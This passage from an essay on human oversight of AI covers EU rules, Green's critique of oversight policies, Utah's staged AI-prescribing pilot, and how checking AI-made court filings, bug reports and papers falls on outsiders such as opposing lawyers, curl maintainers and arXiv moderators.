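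These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and the courts, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The wording addresses several problems that Woods and Bainbridge identified. It requires developers to consider the overseer from the start, and it requires that the overseer have authority and support as well as a duty to sign off. But it sets no minimum for the share of errors an overseer must catch. Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little by itself. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores despite their training.

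Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies from around the world. Some ban fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can recognise bad algorithmic advice and will correct it. Green argues that the evidence mostly contradicts this assumption.

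If the assumption is false, the policies give a false sense of security. An agency and its supplier can both defend a biased or inaccurate algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. The law would then have made the official what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes responsibility for faults that came from the agency's choice of software.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would therefore require it to show that the decision is suitable for one and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

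The evidence on correction partly supports Green's case, because many clinicians and most of the bail judges did worse than the AI they could overrule. But the conclusion that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad, given the results of the MASAI radiologists and the best bail judges. An agency could find out in advance which of these groups its reviewers resemble.

Green's remedy would also take time, which matters if the decisions people make in the meantime are bad. An algorithm with a weak human check could still be better than a tired official with no algorithm, just as Skitka's students did better with the flight aid than without it.

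### Review that can be tested

If a formal duty to oversee is not enough, an organisation can measure what its reviewers achieve, which can depend on small details of the work. In an experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, people who had to type in the right value whenever they flagged an AI error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. An organisation makes the same mistake if it requires a written justification for disagreeing with the AI but not for agreeing.

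*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide how much human review an AI system needs. An organisation first chooses how reliable the finished work must be. It then looks for the cheapest rule that would meet this target by sending cases to a person, and tests the rule on new cases. If the rule fails the test, the system does not qualify.

The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, tried this with 16 systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone had developed kidney damage after a scan. Without human review, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. For 1,000 cases at 10 minutes each, reviewers would spend 16 more hours with GPT-5.4. A buyer who compared only the models' accuracy would miss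 this difference in workload.

A target of 76% still leaves almost a quarter of the answers wrong, and few clinicians would want to sign off on that. The method also needs a model of how well reviewers perform, so its estimates can be too optimistic if reviewers tire or trust the AI too much. But it counts the reviewer's time as a burden and requires evidence before the system goes into use, which is close to what Green wants.

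A pilot in the US state of Utah reduces human review in steps. Since 5 October 2026, the state has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

| Stage | What a physician does |
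|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews every prescription afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample each week |

In the first stage, the physician can prevent a mistake. In the second, the physician can correct it only after the patient has received the prescription, which is acceptable for a mild skin cream but would not be for the clot-dissolving drug in the stroke case. By the third, the physician checks how well the system works and no longer protects each patient.

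Most of the saving comes from that last step. If a check takes 3 minutes, checking the first 500 patients takes 25 hours of a physician's time. Checking a weekly sample of 20 would take 1 hour, whether the AI treated 100 patients that week or 10,000. As in the Swedish screening trial, the physician's workload falls because the protocol requires fewer human checks, not because each check is faster.

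The early stages provide limited evidence about whether this is safe. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100. The chance that the first 100 prescriptions contain no such mistake is 37%, so a clean record at that point would mean little. The chance that 500 contain none is below 1%, but if the physician notices only half of the mistakes, the chance of finding none in 500 is 8%. Utah could measure how many mistakes the physician notices by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue during the first stage, when the physician could stop them before they reached anyone.

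Weekly sampling is also slow to detect a decline in performance. At the same error rate, a physician who caught every mistake in a weekly sample of 20 would find at least one in only about 18% of weeks. A rare but dangerous error could go unnoticed for months, which is one reason to limit the AI to treatments that seldom do serious harm.

The pilot makes it easier to match blame to control. It is fair to ask a physician to justify a prescription they approved in advance, but a physician who checks 20 out of several thousand could not have prevented a mistake in the rest. The company that built the system and the state that approved it had more control over those patients' treatment. If the physician's licence were still at stake for every prescription, the weekly sample, otherwise a sensible way to save time, would make the physician a moral crumple zone, blamed for mistakes they could not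 have prevented.

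## Cases in which outsiders had to do the checking

In Utah's pilot, the state decided in advance how much checking a physician would do. Elsewhere, people have used AI to write court filings, bug reports and research papers, then sent them to others who never agreed to check them. Studies of AI users tend to miss this checking.

### Invented citations in court

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

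Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects such decisions from around the world. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company. The database grew by about five cases a day, although some may be older cases that Charlotin had only just found.

Some judges order payments to the other side because a fine does not repay the people who found the problem. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York told one lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. That would cover about 97 hours of work at $400 an hour. The judge had also ended the case as a punishment, which can make a client lose a claim or defence that might have succeeded.

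Other payments are smaller. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay the opposing lawyers' costs, up to $10,000. Many people who file invented citations are not lawyers. The Canadian Press (2026) describes a Quebec man who represented himself in a dispute with his ex-wife and cited four decisions that did not exist. A lawyer had told him they did not exist, but he filed his argument without removing them. The court ordered him to pay his ex-wife $1,000.

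Unchecked citations can also increase the total work. Suppose a brief cites ten cases and each takes five minutes to look up. If the lawyer who wrote it doesn't spend 50 minutes checking them, the opponent and a court clerk may each spend 50 minutes doing so. An invented case probably takes longer to look up than a real one, because the searcher cannot easily tell when to give up. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in a January 2026 ruling that such errors waste the opponent's and the court's time and money, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). However, opponents and clerks have always read the important cases in a brief, so only part of this time is new.

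### A government report with invented references

The person who finds an error may not be involved in the work. In 2025, Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government an A$440,000 report on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited nonexistent research and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte apologised, corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

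The repayment went to the government, although Rudge had found the errors. The department said the corrections did not change the report's recommendations, so the invented references may have done little harm to the advice. But the department could not know this until someone had rechecked the report.

### Bug reports that became correct

In software, the amount of checking grew even as the AI improved. curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs inside phones, cars and televisions. The project used to run a bug bounty, paying people who reported security flaws. During 2025, it received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and the maintainers had to investigate each one to find that out. In *curl security moves again*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), curl's founder and lead developer, explains that the project stopped paying for reports at the end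 of January 2026.

The reports soon became much better and more frequent. According to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the number of reports doubled and the share describing a real vulnerability returned to about 15% or 16%. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, he writes that false reports have been "practically gone" since the spring and that the new problem, "high volume, high quality", is much harder.

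Ending the payments may have discouraged some bad reports, but Stenberg mostly credits better tools for the change. He told etn.se, in *New problem*, that countless other projects had seen it too.

A correct report creates more work than a false one. Maintainers can close a false report once they have disproved it. For a real vulnerability, they also have to judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish a warning. If a false report takes one hour and a correct one takes five, 30 reports take 42 hours when 3 are correct and 102 hours when 18 are. Maintainers would then work 60 more hours to give users 15 more fixes.

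In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg writes that he was spending almost all his days on security reports. He already worked about 50 hours a week, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. The project has no legal duty to most of its users, but he says the team feels responsible for software it helped put on so many devices. Some maintainers also sell support contracts that oblige them to keep curl secure.

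The work has made curl safer. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanning service to find a flaw that might have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely but called the flaw one of curl's worst in a long time. The team fixed it and 21 less serious flaws in a release on 14 October.

Correct findings can still be unimportant. In November, the same service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that three were not bugs. The last report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 reports identified a real problem, but most of those described situations that no user had ever run into. The maintainers still had to do most of the payoff judgement, which meant deciding which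 problems mattered.

### Papers and misprints

Researchers use arXiv, a free online archive, to share papers before or without formal peer review. Its volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. If each ticket took 15 minutes, that month's tickets would take about 2,250 hours, or the work of about 14 full-time people.

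Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month, regardless of quality. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers can spare, even though a researcher with AI and an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days. On this view, arXiv has limited submissions in response to the shortage of checking that Catalini and colleagues predict.

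Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, has long asked readers to find mistakes in his books, including *The Art of Computer Programming*, and awards $2.56 for each one. On his *Recent News* page, he asks readers for help with the answers to some of his most technical exercises, where errors are hardest to avoid. In November 2026, he paused accepting error reports.

The pause does not mean that the reports were wrong, and Knuth is not hostile to AI. In March, after Claude solved a problem he had worked on for weeks, he wrote "What a joy it is" to learn of the solution (quoted in Willison's *4 posts tagged "donald-knuth"*). A reader who uses AI to find a real mistake is doing what Knuth asked for. But AI can cut the reader's search from hours to minutes without shortening the time an author needs to confirm the mistake and correct the text. If 100 readers each send one correct report,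 the author still has to read all 100.

### Measures against bad submissions

Most measures tried so far are meant to make submitters check their own work. Asking them to disclose their use of AI did little for curl. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that Stenberg added a question about AI to the submission form, but after three or four honest answers, people stopped admitting to using it. He also tried bans, which people could evade with new accounts, and public shaming, which helped somewhat but not enough.

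Asking reporters whether they used AI would be of limited use now, even if they all answered honestly. Stenberg says AI played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl received over a few months of 2026, so the answers would no longer help him decide which reports to read first.

Penalties work better when the submitter has a reputation and a career to lose. Economist Writing Every Day reports that in May 2026 arXiv announced action against every listed author if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or leftover chatbot remarks. ChatAI describes the penalty as a one-year ban. This gives every co-author a reason to read the paper. But somebody still has to find the evidence, and Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes doubts about whether arXiv can do that on a large scale.

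Courts have imposed penalties for AI errors in filings since 2023, and the number of cases has kept rising. The rise does not prove that penalties fail, because far more people now use AI and there might have been more cases without penalties. Some courts have gone beyond penalties. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new rule in one US state that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. Lawyers cannot meet such a rule just by buying a specialist tool. The library cites a 2025 article in which AI legal research tools that look up real documents still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

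A refundable fee could have a similar effect before anyone checks a report. Suppose a project charged a $20 deposit for each report and returned it if the problem was real. Someone whose reports are right 5% of the time would lose an average of $19 per report, while someone who is right 90% of the time would lose $2. The deposit would discourage careless reports but do little to reduce a large number of correct ones. It might also deter people who find a serious flaw by chance and do not want to pay to report it.

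### Measures against too many submissions

A limit on the number of submissions can reduce the load whether or not the submissions are correct, as long as people cannot get around it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large research groups to avoid arXiv's limit by taking turns to submit. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions rose by another 4% in October, the first month of the limit, to a record 42,152. Over the previous two years they had grown by an average of just under 3% a month. So there is no sign yet that the limit has slowed overall growth, though one month is a short test and nobody knows how many papers authors held back.

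curl tried a complete break. It refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg writes that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing new features, fixing documentation and taking holidays. No emergency arose. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, and he expected some of the reports to arrive in August instead.

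The break also tested whether companies would pay for faster checking. None of curl's commercial users bought a support contract to keep access to the team in July. Stenberg concludes they were not worried. They may also have expected to get the fixes free in August, or hoped another company would pay.

Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, so that others can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that the change does not reduce the work for each report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. The change might spread the work among more people, but it is too early to tell.

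AI can also do some of the checking. Charlotin has built a program that looks for invented references, a task that suits software because a cited case either exists or does not. Establishing whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument is harder, and the *Mata* lawyers misrepresented real cases as well as inventing others. curl's maintainers use AI to review proposed changes to the code, and Stenberg says they would let in more bugs without it, though it has not replaced the human reviewers. Many AI reports now come with a small program that reproduces the problem, which makes them quicker to confirm. But the reports run to hundreds of lines, and Stenberg would like submitters to begin with a short explanation in their own words.

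### What reported cases leave out

These cases show that work can move to outsiders, but not how often it does. Charlotin's database contains 2,184 court decisions, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI over the same period. If there were 10 million, about one in 4,600 led to a recorded case. The database also includes only cases in which a court addressed the problem, so it misses false citations that nobody noticed or that lawyers quietly withdrew. A rising count may be partly due to judges becoming more alert. The same caution applies to the 100 British cases, some of them only suspected, in Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

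Failures also attract more attention than successes. Courts don't write judgments about lawyers who use AI to write accurate briefs in half the time, and newspapers don't cover consultants' correct reports. curl is unusual because Stenberg has published both the benefits and the harms. He says AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months but also exhausted his team. His account comes from one exceptionally widely used program, although maintainers of dozens of other large projects reported the same trend when he asked them.

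For a study in *The Lancet*, which ChatAI describes, researchers at Columbia University examined 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found fabricated references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The rate had risen tenfold, but more than 99% of papers still had no fabricated references that the researchers could detect. An editor who wants to catch the one paper with fabricated references has to check the references in all 277. At 40 references a paper and one minute each, checking them by hand would take about 185 hours.
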